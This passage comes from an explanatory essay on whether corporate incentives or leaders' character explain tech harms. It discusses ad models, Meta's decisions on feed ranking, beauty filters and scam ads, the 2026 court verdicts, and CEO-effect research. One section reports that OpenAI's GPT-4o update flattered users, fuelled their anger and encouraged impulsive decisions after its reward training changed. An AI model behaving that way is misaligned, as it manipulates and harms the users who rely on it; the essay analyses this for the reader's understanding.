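Ads can also harm people by persuading them to buy things they don't need. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (2025), Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues modeled a platform that mixes entertainment with ads for one company's product. The product suits only some viewers. An ad gives each viewer a good or bad impression of the product. Viewers the product suits are more likely to get a good impression, but some of the others get one too.

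Sophisticated users know how often ads mislead in this way, while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realize how closely the company has tailored the ads to them.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 70% of those users and 30% of the rest, but naive users think a good impression always means the product suits them.

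| | Sophisticated users | Naive users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the product suits them before the ad | 50% | 50% |
| After a good impression | 70% | 100% |
| After a bad impression | 30% | 23% |
| Average after the ad | 50% | 62% |

The ad helps sophisticated users choose better, but it doesn't make them more optimistic about the product on average. In the model, people buy more in proportion to how strongly they believe the product suits them, so the ad raises total sales only among naive users, and the company will pay the platform only to reach them.

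The platform then shows naive users as many ads as they will tolerate, which is a lot because they think the ads are more useful than they are. Their inflated demand lets the company raise its price, and sophisticated users pay the higher price too, even if they never saw an ad. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ads mislead often enough, both groups end up worse off than if the platform had never existed. When ads seldom mislead, the platform prefers to charge a subscription.

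That comparison is harsher than it would be in real life. The platform in the basic model is a monopolist that captures all the value of its entertainment, so users have no enjoyment left to offset what they lose as shoppers. Many people get something from Facebook or YouTube that they don't pay for.

Competition helps less when companies advertise. If two companies sell identical products without ads, each undercuts the other until the price falls to what the product costs to make. With ads, people form different impressions of the two products. Someone who has a good impression of only one will pay extra for it, so both companies can charge more than their costs. In some cases the price is even higher than a single seller would have charged without ads.

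Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem either. Two platforms that charge subscriptions undercut each other until the fee is zero. If ads are informative enough to influence people, the platforms can still make money from advertising, and showing fewer ads wouldn't win over naive users, who like them. Naive users see fewer ads than a monopolist would show them, but both they and the users who understand the ads remain worse off than if everyone understood them correctly. This is one reason Acemoglu and colleagues look to taxes on digital advertising.

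This is a strong version of the argument that incentives explain harm better than leaders' character does, because nobody in the model intends to deceive anyone, and a scrupulous platform that showed fewer ads would lose naive users to its competitor. However, the result depends on people trusting ads too much. If they were too suspicious, the mechanism would disappear, though companies would then have little reason to buy ads.

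### What Facebook users would pay to avoid ads

Facebook has run what looks like an ideal test of whether ads harm users. Since 2013 it has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen 0.5% or so of its users. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month, and later paid a small random sample of those who accepted and stayed off.

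Facebook users who saw ads wanted about as much money to leave the platform as users who didn't. The median was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. If ads made Facebook much worse, users who saw them should have been willing to leave for less. Either the ads bother people very little, or finding useful products makes up for the annoyance.

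Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in a 2024 version of the paper that users with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Hiding toxic posts in the browser experiment led to almost exactly the same reduction. In the ads study, the reduction came with no detectable loss to users, which is another reason not to measure benefit by time spent.

Four of the seven authors worked at Meta and a fifth had worked there during the research, which is a reason for some caution, although no outsider could have run such an experiment without the company. The larger problem is that the experiment tested the effect of seeing ads, not the effect of a business model based on advertising. People in the ad-free group still used a Facebook that the company had built to earn money from other users' attention. If it ranked posts to keep people scrolling, it did so for both groups, so comparing them can't reveal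 the effect of that ranking. An ad-free Facebook funded by subscriptions might have had a very different newsfeed.

The experiment can't detect the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, either. When advertising raises the price of a product, people who never see the ads pay more too. Acemoglu and colleagues read the result as a sign that advertising may mainly harm whole markets rather than the person who sees the ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what happens when one user stops seeing ads while everyone else still sees them, and they suspect that some of the wider effects of advertising are good for users.

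The researchers also didn't vary how many ads people saw or how much personal data Facebook used to choose them, so the finding can't show that doubling the ads or making them more intrusive would be harmless. And a person's price for giving up Facebook measures how much they want it. A teenager who can't put the phone down at midnight might demand a lot of money to give up Facebook for a month, and the survey would record that as a benefit.

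## What companies did when a known harm was costly to fix

Leaked documents and court exhibits sometimes show what a company does when its own staff propose a safer option to the person in charge. Experiments can't show this, although they can estimate what a platform would lose by choosing that option. The documents and exhibits cover three decisions at Meta in some detail, and OpenAI has published its own account of a fourth.

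### Facebook's news feed

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts that got friends and family interacting, and less professionally made video. He cited research that interacting was better for people than watching passively, and warned that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, based on company memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

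Facebook then ranked posts by how many "meaningful social interactions" it expected them to produce. A like earned one point, a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Ten significant comments, even furious ones, therefore counted as much as 300 likes before Facebook adjusted for how the people were connected.

The change did what Facebook wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook's own data scientists soon wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019, two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%.

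The proposed fix was to remove a boost for posts likely to draw comments or reshares as they spread from user to user. In early tests on health and civic posts, removing the boost reduced false content, and Facebook removed it for those topics in spring 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg about going further. She told colleagues afterward that he was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric.

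Stepanov's memo is good evidence of who decided and why, but it doesn't include the cost in dollars or the size of loss that would have been "material." Any company that sells attention might set the same condition, which fits the incentive account. But Zuckerberg set it himself, using a metric he had introduced two years earlier. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, told CBS News that the focus on growth "starts at the top with Mark."

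Facebook said in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics, and that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system. By then, Facebook had faced months of criticism over the attack on the US Capitol, so leaving the ranking alone had probably become more damaging to the company.

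### Instagram filters that imitate plastic surgery

In 2019, Instagram executives were discussing whether to lift a temporary ban on photo filters that imitate plastic surgery. Meta had consulted 18 outside experts. A lawyer for the young woman who later sued Meta in Los Angeles said that all 18 had raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026).

Emails from the trial show that the company was divided over its ban on the filters. The Jerusalem Post reported that Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg warned that people would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth ahead of responsibility if it lifted the ban. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to allow the filters but stop recommending them. In the emails, staff described this option as "a notable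 well-being risk" that would do less damage to growth.

A group of US states had already given a more detailed account in a 2023 complaint against Meta. They alleged that a proposal to ban the filters had unanimous support until an executive relayed Zuckerberg's doubts that the filters "represent real harm," according to Silicon Republic. The states said Zuckerberg had received memos on the experts' views, but in April 2020 he canceled a meeting on the subject and vetoed the ban (Fortune, 2023).

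Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he hadn't seen enough evidence of harm and had a "high bar" for limiting people's expression. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that he said removing the filters altogether would have been "paternalistic." One employee, a mother of two, had written to him that she respected his decision but wanted it on record that she thought it was wrong.

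Character explains this decision better than it explains the other two Meta decisions. The reported emails include no figure for the growth Instagram would have lost, but the temporary ban had already lasted for months without threatening the company or Zuckerberg's job. The cost of the fix (C) was therefore almost certainly within his discretion (D). Several colleagues would have chosen differently with the same owners and competitors, although a communications team's job is to worry about criticism, and it might be less cautious if it were responsible for growth.

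Zuckerberg may have meant what he said about expression. If a leader demands strong proof before restricting what people can do to their own photographs, his character is also shaping the decision, even if he never considers money.

### How long teenagers stay on Instagram

Other exhibits concerned how much teenagers use the app. One was a 2022 list of "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. KVIA reported that Zuckerberg denied these were goals and said they were what Meta expected to see if it did good work.

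He also argued that harming users would be bad for business, because people who don't feel safe eventually leave, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). But in the six-week browser experiment, people spent less time on Facebook when they couldn't see toxic posts, so a bad experience doesn't reliably or quickly drive people away, though it may over several years.

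A separate case in New Mexico produced evidence similar to the earlier example of late-night notifications. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a May 2020 presentation in which Meta staff drew an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent." In August 2022, staff estimated that 7.4% of the teenagers using Instagram each week were on it at hours when most people would be losing sleep. The court also heard about a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like."

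These documents show that Meta knew about a risk and knew that sending fewer notifications would reduce use. They don't identify a meeting where someone turned down a particular fix, so they are weaker evidence of who was responsible than the emails about filters.

### What the juries and the judge decided

On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, $6 million, half as compensation and half as punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). At its 2026 pace, Meta takes in that much revenue in about nine minutes, but about 2,000 related lawsuits were pending. If Meta lost them all on the same terms, it would owe more than $8 billion.

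A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks to its young users. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the same case that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, meaning they unreasonably interfered with the community's shared rights. He ordered Meta to set up a $567 million fund to repair the damage, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. That averages three hours a day, so it would affect only the heaviest users. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the measures apply only in New Mexico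 and have no deadline.

Meta said it would appeal both verdicts and the nuisance ruling. It says it works hard to protect teenagers and is open about how difficult harmful content is to find (WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). It also says no one can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. Its experts testified that studies haven't definitively shown that social media causes mental illness, but Biedscheid thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence.

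Kaley's lawyers said the documents proved that company leaders "repeatedly chose profits over children's safety," according to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jurors could find negligence without agreeing with that. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that they found, by 10 votes to 2, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous. But on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, they had to decide only whether the company knew or reasonably should have known. Leaders can be negligent because they are greedy, careless or honestly mistaken about the evidence.

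The punitive award comes closer to a finding about motive, since California law allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. But malice there includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, for whatever reason. Biedscheid similarly found that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement in ways that harm teenagers. His finding was about what the company knew, which could be the same whether its leader was callous or under pressure from investors.

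The cases also partly support the incentive account. The Los Angeles jury found YouTube negligent as well, and Biedscheid wrote that Meta shares responsibility with companies such as Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. They all sell attention to advertisers but have different leaders, so Zuckerberg's personality can't be the whole explanation.

### Fraudulent ads on Meta

Meta's documents on fraudulent advertising give the costs in dollars. Reuters began reporting on the documents in November 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles.

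In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and banned medical products, would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of that year's revenue. They estimated that scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year and were shown to users about 15 billion times a day.

| Meta's internal estimate | Amount | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
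| Revenue from all ads for scams and banned goods | about $16 billion in 2024 | 10.1% |
| Revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud | about $7 billion a year | 4.3% |
| Expected fines over scam ads | up to $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser's identity | about $2 billion | 1.2% |
| Revenue that could be lost by blocking unverified advertisers | up to $7.9 billion a year | 4.8% |
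| Most that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost Meta | $135 million in the first half of 2025 | 0.15% |

The last percentage is a share of half a year's revenue. The others are shares of the $164.5 billion that Meta earned in 2024.

Meta's staff weighed the gains from fraud against the penalties, much as in the rule from the opening section. In November 2024, they noted that the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. If nothing replaced those ads, removing them would cost Meta $7 billion in the first year and avoid at most $1 billion in fines, so C would be about $6 billion. C would be lower if honest advertisers bought the space.

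Meta's 0.15% limit on lost revenue is the clearest example of a company writing a cost ceiling into its procedures. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager overseeing the work wrote. Honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. By Meta's own projection, ads for scams and banned goods brought in $135 million about every three days.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support his account. After executives presented a plan to Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to reduce the share of revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the 0.15% figure. Meta could have met this target and kept to a 0.15% limit only if other ads replaced most of the lost revenue,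 or if the limit covered just part of its enforcement.

Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but wouldn't give it. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

Meta's decision on identity checks is easier to interpret because Google made the opposite one. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff thought that such checks would reduce scams and that the company could introduce them in any country within six weeks. Reuters reported that Meta nevertheless decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that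 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

Google also depends on advertising, so the advertising model alone can't explain Meta's refusal. But the two companies may have faced different costs, which would make the comparison weaker evidence about their leaders. Google's search advertisers could include fewer disreputable sellers, in which case Google would lose less money by verifying advertisers.

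Taiwan's government threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company verified its advertisers there. But Meta recovered much of the revenue because its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries.

Zuckerberg's role in these decisions is less clear. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's ad revenue from China. Staff then wrote that the team had to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck." Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Reuters couldn't find out what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said the team was always temporary. He also said Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including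 in China.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

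OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, and its other tests looked good. OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call." OpenAI didn't name the person who made the decision in its account.

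Holding back one update for a few weeks to look into the testers' doubts would have been safer and would probably have cost OpenAI little. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Almost any leader who had understood the harm would have accepted the delay, so the decision to release it looks more like a failure to recognize the harm than a refusal to give up money.

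Incentives may still have affected what OpenAI noticed. Its trials measured ratings, preferences and usage patterns, none of which would quickly reveal a person's growing dependence on a flattering chatbot. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the company's own guidelines, which discourage flattery. If OpenAI had cared as much about those guidelines as about user ratings, it would have had a test for flattery.

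OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block future releases even when metrics looked good. This rule counters the pressure to increase engagement, and keeping it would be evidence that procedures can protect safety as well as revenue. Hitzig cited later reports about daily users that suggest the pressure continued. OpenAI's principle against optimizing for time spent doesn't rule out a target for daily users, since a person can use an app every day for only a minute.

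### The limits of internal documents

Leakers and trial lawyers select which internal documents to reveal, so memos in which executives approved a safety proposal are less likely to appear. Haugen, for example, took documents that alarmed her. Stone complained that the documents on scam ads "present a selective view," which would be true of almost any collection of leaked documents or trial exhibits.

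The record does include some costly fixes. Facebook began verifying political advertisers in 2018 and removed the harmful ranking boost from health and civic posts in 2020. These decisions don't excuse the company's refusals to fix other harms, but any estimate of how often Meta puts revenue first would need to count them, and outsiders don't know how many more there are.

Internal documents can also mislead readers about the people in them. Stepanov's memo is her summary of what Zuckerberg said, written for colleagues who needed to know whether to continue. A junior researcher's warning shows that the researcher was worried, but not that the chief executive read it. A company that studies the harms it causes also leaves more incriminating evidence than one that doesn't, so its lawyers may advise against such research.

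A company's public explanation has the opposite bias. OpenAI was unusually frank about its technical mistakes in its explanation, but it chose what to include and did not discuss revenue or competition.

### Whether the rules or the founder decided

The 0.15% limit on what enforcement could cost is the best evidence here for the incentive account. A manager who cared deeply about fraud victims would have faced the same limit as one who didn't, so replacing the manager wouldn't have changed it. A product team that can't release a fix if engagement falls is similarly constrained, whoever is on the team. Once a company has turned its need for revenue into a procedure, hundreds of people can follow that procedure without any of them making a callous choice.

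But someone has to approve the procedure, and at Meta that is ultimately Zuckerberg. Fortune (2021) reported that one former employee described his power as dictatorial. Meta was planning up to $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, about twelve times the $6 billion that removing the riskiest scam ads might have cost, and investors couldn't have removed him over either expense. The limit on enforcement therefore probably reflected what Meta's leaders were willing to give up (W) more than what they could give up (D).

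The case for character is stronger where Zuckerberg personally rejected a safer option that his staff wanted, as he did with the filters. He also put a strict condition on the wider change to the news feed. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that in 2024 he scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions had made them boring. Meta didn't comment. If the sources are right, his impatience with caution extended to a product that was not yet an important source of revenue.

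Even a consistent pattern doesn't show that Zuckerberg is unusual. He has run Meta since he founded it, so its records contain no other chief executive to compare him with.

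## How much chief executives change what companies do

Unlike Meta, most large companies have had several chief executives, and researchers have been comparing companies' results under different chief executives since the early 1970s. They usually study profit, because listed companies have to report it. Profit doesn't measure safety, but if a new chief executive hardly ever changed a company's profit, it would be surprising for one to often change anything harder to influence.

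### How researchers measure the CEO effect

The standard method, variance decomposition, splits the differences between companies' results into parts associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. The table shows four invented companies' return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns. Each company replaced its chief executive after the second year.

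| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average under first leader | Average under second leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software A | 16 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 17 |
| Software B | 10 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Grocer C | 14 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Grocer D | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The average of all sixteen results is 10%. A researcher then works through the differences in order:

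1. **Year.** Years 1 and 3 average 11% and the others 9%, so each year is 1 point from the overall average.
2. **Industry.** The software companies average 12% and the grocers 8%, a gap of 2 points either way.
3. **Company.** Each company's own average is 3 points above or below its industry's.
4. **Leader.** Software A's average is 15%. Its first leader was 2 points below that and its second 2 points above. At Software B it was the other way round, and at the grocers the change of leader made no difference.

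Software A's 16% in the first year is therefore the overall average of 10%, plus 1 point for the year, 2 for the industry and 3 for the company, minus 2 for the leader, plus an unexplained 2.

The researcher squares these gaps, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel, and averages them over the sixteen results. The averages are 1 for the year, 4 for the industry, 9 for the company, 2 for the leader and 4 unexplained, which add up to 20. The CEO effect is the leader's share of that total, 2 out of 20, or 10%.

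That sounds small, but Software A's return rose by almost a third under its second leader. The CEO effect can be modest across many companies and still be very large at a few. The effect is also a share of the *differences* in profit, not of profit itself. University of Georgia's *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?* blurs this distinction by quoting the management researcher Tim Quigley as saying that chief executives account for about a quarter of a company's profit. He adds, correctly, that a large effect doesn't mean leaders are good, because it includes the damage bad leaders do.

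Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, found that the chief executive accounted for 13.4% of the differences in American companies' return on assets. The company accounted for 19.1%, the industry for 11.8% and the year for 3.6%. About half remained unexplained. Most estimates of the CEO effect are near 15%.

The order of the steps matters a lot, because researchers attribute to leaders only the variation they haven't already attributed to the company. When Quigley and Graffin analyzed their own data with leaders first, the CEO effect rose from 18% to 52.8%. If one founder had run Software A for all four years, its 3-point lead over its industry would count entirely as a company effect. Researchers using this method usually drop companies that had only one chief executive in the period, which would exclude Meta.

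### How much of it is luck

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that these studies attribute the effects of luck to CEOs. He replaced companies' profits with random numbers and left the rest of the data alone, so the true CEO effect was zero. As Quigley and Graffin recount, the random numbers still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for real profits. Fitza estimated that the part of the CEO effect clearly distinguishable from luck was between 3.9% and 5.0%.

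Random numbers in the invented companies' table would also produce a CEO effect, averaging 20%, twice the one in the example, because two years are too few for a leader's luck to even out. In larger samples, the size of the error can be calculated by subtracting the number of companies from the number of leaders and dividing by the number of yearly results. Quigley and Graffin had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, a difference of 2,228, and 20,348 yearly results. Dividing 2,228 by 20,348 gives 11%, the same CEO effect they found when they repeated Fitza's experiment. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), which covers every company in Hungary, also calls the measurement error from short tenures severe.

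Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza had subtracted too much. All the differences in his simulation were random, but many differences in real data come from the industry or the company, so there is less random variation that could be mistaken for a CEO effect. With a standard correction for the number of leaders and companies in the model, the CEO effect was 13.0% for real profits and zero for random numbers. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely leaders' underlying results vary instead of relying on each leader's raw average, and found an effect of 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random numbers.

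These corrections deal with luck that changes from year to year, but not with luck that lasts for a leader's whole tenure, such as the recall of faulty ignitions that Mary Barra inherited at General Motors. Quigley and Graffin concede that they can't separate such lasting luck from leadership, but they expect it to cancel out over many leaders, since it hides some real differences and exaggerates others.

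Lasting luck probably doesn't cancel out. Suppose half of all leaders truly add 2 points to their company's return and the other half subtract 2, so the average squared gap from the average return is 4. If lasting luck adds or subtracts another 2 points at random, a quarter of leaders end up at +4, a quarter at −4 and half at zero, and the average squared gap rises to 8. Luck has hidden the real effects of half the leaders but doubled the variation that researchers attribute to leaders.

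In reply, Fitza (2017) argued in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. The strength of his argument depends on how much of a company's luck lasts, which is hard to measure.

Another test is whether knowing who is in charge helps a model predict company results outside its training data. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years and found no substantial gain in accuracy. Close to 100 alternative models produced the same result. *Contextualized CEO Effect* responds that such models include too little information about the leaders. Adding text about chief executives' backgrounds and their companies' circumstances explained another 3.54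 percentage points of the variation in results outside the training data, though some of that gain may come from the added information about the companies.

For profit, then, the CEO effect could plausibly be anything from a few percent to about a fifth.

### Whether leaders matter more than they used to

Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, applied the multilevel model to 1,015 American companies over 60 years. The table gives shares of the variation in return on assets, omitting the small share associated with the year.

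| Period | Industry | Company | Chief executive | Unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1969 | 12.1% | 44.4% | 13.8% | 25.7% |
| 1970–1989 | 1.9% | 24.5% | 17.8% | 52.9% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.8% | 18.1% | 22.9% | 54.9% |

Over this period, companies' returns also came to vary about three times as widely around the average. The part of that variation associated with the leader therefore grew roughly fourfold in percentage points of return.

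Quigley and Hambrick suggest that chief executives' influence grew because competition got faster and leaders had more options, such as moving work abroad. They also point to investors who began to demand the highest possible returns, which pushed chief executives toward bolder decisions. If that is right, an incentive that applied to everyone made leaders differ more, because people who take big risks succeed and fail in different ways. Fitza's objection also applies here. If business became less predictable, the effect of lasting luck may have grown along with the effect of leadership.

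### When a chief executive dies or falls ill

Sudden deaths give a cleaner test because boards cannot choose when they happen. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, collected 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives. From the day of the death to three trading days later, the change in the company's share price differed from the expected change, in either direction, by an average of 3.0% in 1950–1969 and 7.9% in 1990–2009. The price rose in 100 of the 240 cases, which suggests that investors expected the next leader to do better.

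Some of the share-price movement after a chief executive's death has nothing to do with that person's ability. In 1990–2009, the death of a board chair who wasn't chief executive moved the share price by 4.3%. Share prices also reflect only investors' beliefs, though these seem to have some basis. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) found in *Good and Bad CEOs* that the market's reaction to a chief executive's death predicted changes in the company's operating performance. They conclude that chief executives are important and that many reduce their company's value.

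Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, found that Danish companies did worse after their chief executive or someone in the chief executive's close family died. The death of a board member had no such effect. A 2020 paper with the same title, by Bennedsen and colleagues, examined chief executives' hospital stays using data on 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. These stays significantly affected profitability and investment, especially at growing and family-controlled companies. Other senior executives' stays had no similar effect on performance. The board's choice of leader can't explain the result, because the same person ran the company before and after the illness.

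These studies provide the best evidence that chief executives cause changes, but they compare having a leader at work with not having one. A company might suffer from the absence of either a ruthless chief executive or a scrupulous one, so the studies don't show that the two would have run it differently, as the character view requires. The companies were also mostly small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle found that other top managers in large American companies matter too, though less than the chief executive.

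### Conduct instead of profit

Profit figures can't show whether a leader made the safer choice. A chief executive who removed profitable scam ads might report the same fall in revenue as one who sold ads poorly. *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) is the closest large study of conduct. It concerns corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond the law and benefit people other than the owners.

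Wernicke and colleagues used ratings of American companies in six areas, including products, employees, the environment and human rights. The rating agency lists possible strengths and concerns for each area and marks which ones a company has. A company's score is its strengths minus its concerns. The main sample covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies between 1993 and 2015.

*Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) compares leaders with what they inherited. Suppose three leaders in a row score 5, 10 and 12. The usual method puts the second leader 1 point above the company's average of 9, while this one puts the same leader 5 points above the predecessor. Applied to profit, it gives a CEO effect of 38.5%, much larger than other methods do. FORRT's entry on the paper lists one replication, which generally confirmed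 that the effect is high.

The method gave a CEO effect on social responsibility of 29.8% with the main ratings and 30.3% with a second set. Other methods gave lower figures for the main ratings, partly because they need different samples.

| How Wernicke and colleagues compared leaders | CEO effect on social responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| Only leaders who ran at least two companies | 6.8% |
| All leaders, after taking out company averages | 12.7% |
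| Leaders who moved, plus others at the same companies | 15.3% |
| Multilevel model | 22.3% |
| Each leader against what he or she inherited | 29.8% |

The highest figure probably overstates what leaders cause. If a company's score changes after a new leader arrives and its industry's doesn't, the change is mostly attributed to the leader, even if a new owner or a lawsuit caused it. To check whether boards had replaced the leader and changed policy at the same time, Wernicke and colleagues looked at 359 cases where the previous leader had died, fallen ill or retired normally. The CEO effect was still 26.9%. This makes it less likely that simultaneous policy changes explain the effect, but boards still chose the successors and may have chosen them to carry out a policy.

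The chief executive accounted for 26.5% of the differences in strengths, or good conduct, and the industry for 2.4%. For concerns, which are closer to harm, the chief executive's share was 21.2% and the industry's was 13.5%. Leaders still mattered, but bad conduct depended more than good conduct on what business the company was in, as the incentive account would predict. For products alone, the category closest to safety, the chief executive's share was 26.4%.

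The cost of these decisions is a bigger reason for caution. Wernicke and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's 500 largest companies spend $20 billion a year on social responsibility, or about $40 million each. Removing Meta's riskiest scam ads might have cost about $6 billion. Both sides should expect leaders to differ over spending of $40 million a year, so a large CEO effect on that spending is weak evidence about choices that cost a hundred times as much.

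### Leaders who move, and what they are like

A leader's habits are easier to separate from a company's when the same person runs more than one. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers from company to company. If a manager borrows more than is usual for one company and then does the same at the next, the habit probably belongs to the manager. They found such patterns in investment, finance and organization. They also found that managers with an MBA tended to be more aggressive and those from older generations more conservative. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) found that managers who move between companies also help explain how exposed those companies are to risk.

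A habit that a manager keeps at a new company is good evidence of character. But few chief executives run a second large company, and those who do may be unusual. The 6.8% figure for social responsibility is based on 48 such executives. Boards may also hire a manager because of a known style. A board that wants to cut costs will look for someone who has cut them before, and the cuts that follow are due partly to the manager and partly to the board's reasons for hiring them.

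Wernicke and colleagues summarize other studies, which link companies' social responsibility to their leaders' greed, charisma and political views. Companies whose chief executives showed hubris, or excessive self-confidence, had lower social responsibility ratings. Companies with narcissistic chief executives had higher ratings, perhaps because these executives enjoy being admired for good works, so a high rating is poor evidence of a conscientious leader.

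There is much less evidence on how much chief executives affect serious misconduct and product safety. Wernicke and colleagues mention research on misconduct by chief executives with particular backgrounds, but in 2022 they still listed estimating the overall CEO effect on misconduct as future work.

### Discretion, and why founders may be different

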